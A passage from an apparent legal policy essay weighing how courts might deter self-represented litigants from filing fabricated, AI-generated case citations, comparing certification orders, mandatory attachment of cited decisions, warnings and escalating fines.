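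In *Prescott v. Beall* (2025), a federal judge ordered a self-represented litigant to state in every future filing that he had personally checked each citation and that it supported his point. But a litigant can sign such a statement without checking anything. The earlier idea of ignoring any citation filed without its source attached is harder to evade, and it works whatever the filer can afford.

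If courts required filers to attach the decisions they cite, filers without a subscription would need an exception for decisions found only in paid databases. Courts could test the requirement by applying it in a random half of self-represented cases and comparing the errors in the two halves.

Courts can impose higher costs on people who repeat an error after a warning. Brownfield's $500 fine, for example, came with a warning of a "more severe sanction" next time. This treats an honest beginner fairly, but warnings often come late. If half of unchecked briefs contain an error and others notice 30% of those, a careless filer will have submitted six or seven briefs on average by the time someone catches an error. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, about four in five AI-flagged complaints came from people appearing for the first time, so few of them could have been warned in an earlier case. Buckland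 proposes giving every litigant a notice when a case begins, which would avoid that delay.

Warnings have a mixed record at best. The man in the website case apologized for AI errors and then kept filing fake citations. Such examples overstate how often warnings fail, because a litigant who heeds one leaves no second decision to count. After a warning, the court also knows whose citations to check. Checking everything that one litigant files costs far less than checking everyone, and in the table even $2,000 is enough to matter when all of a litigant's filings are checked.
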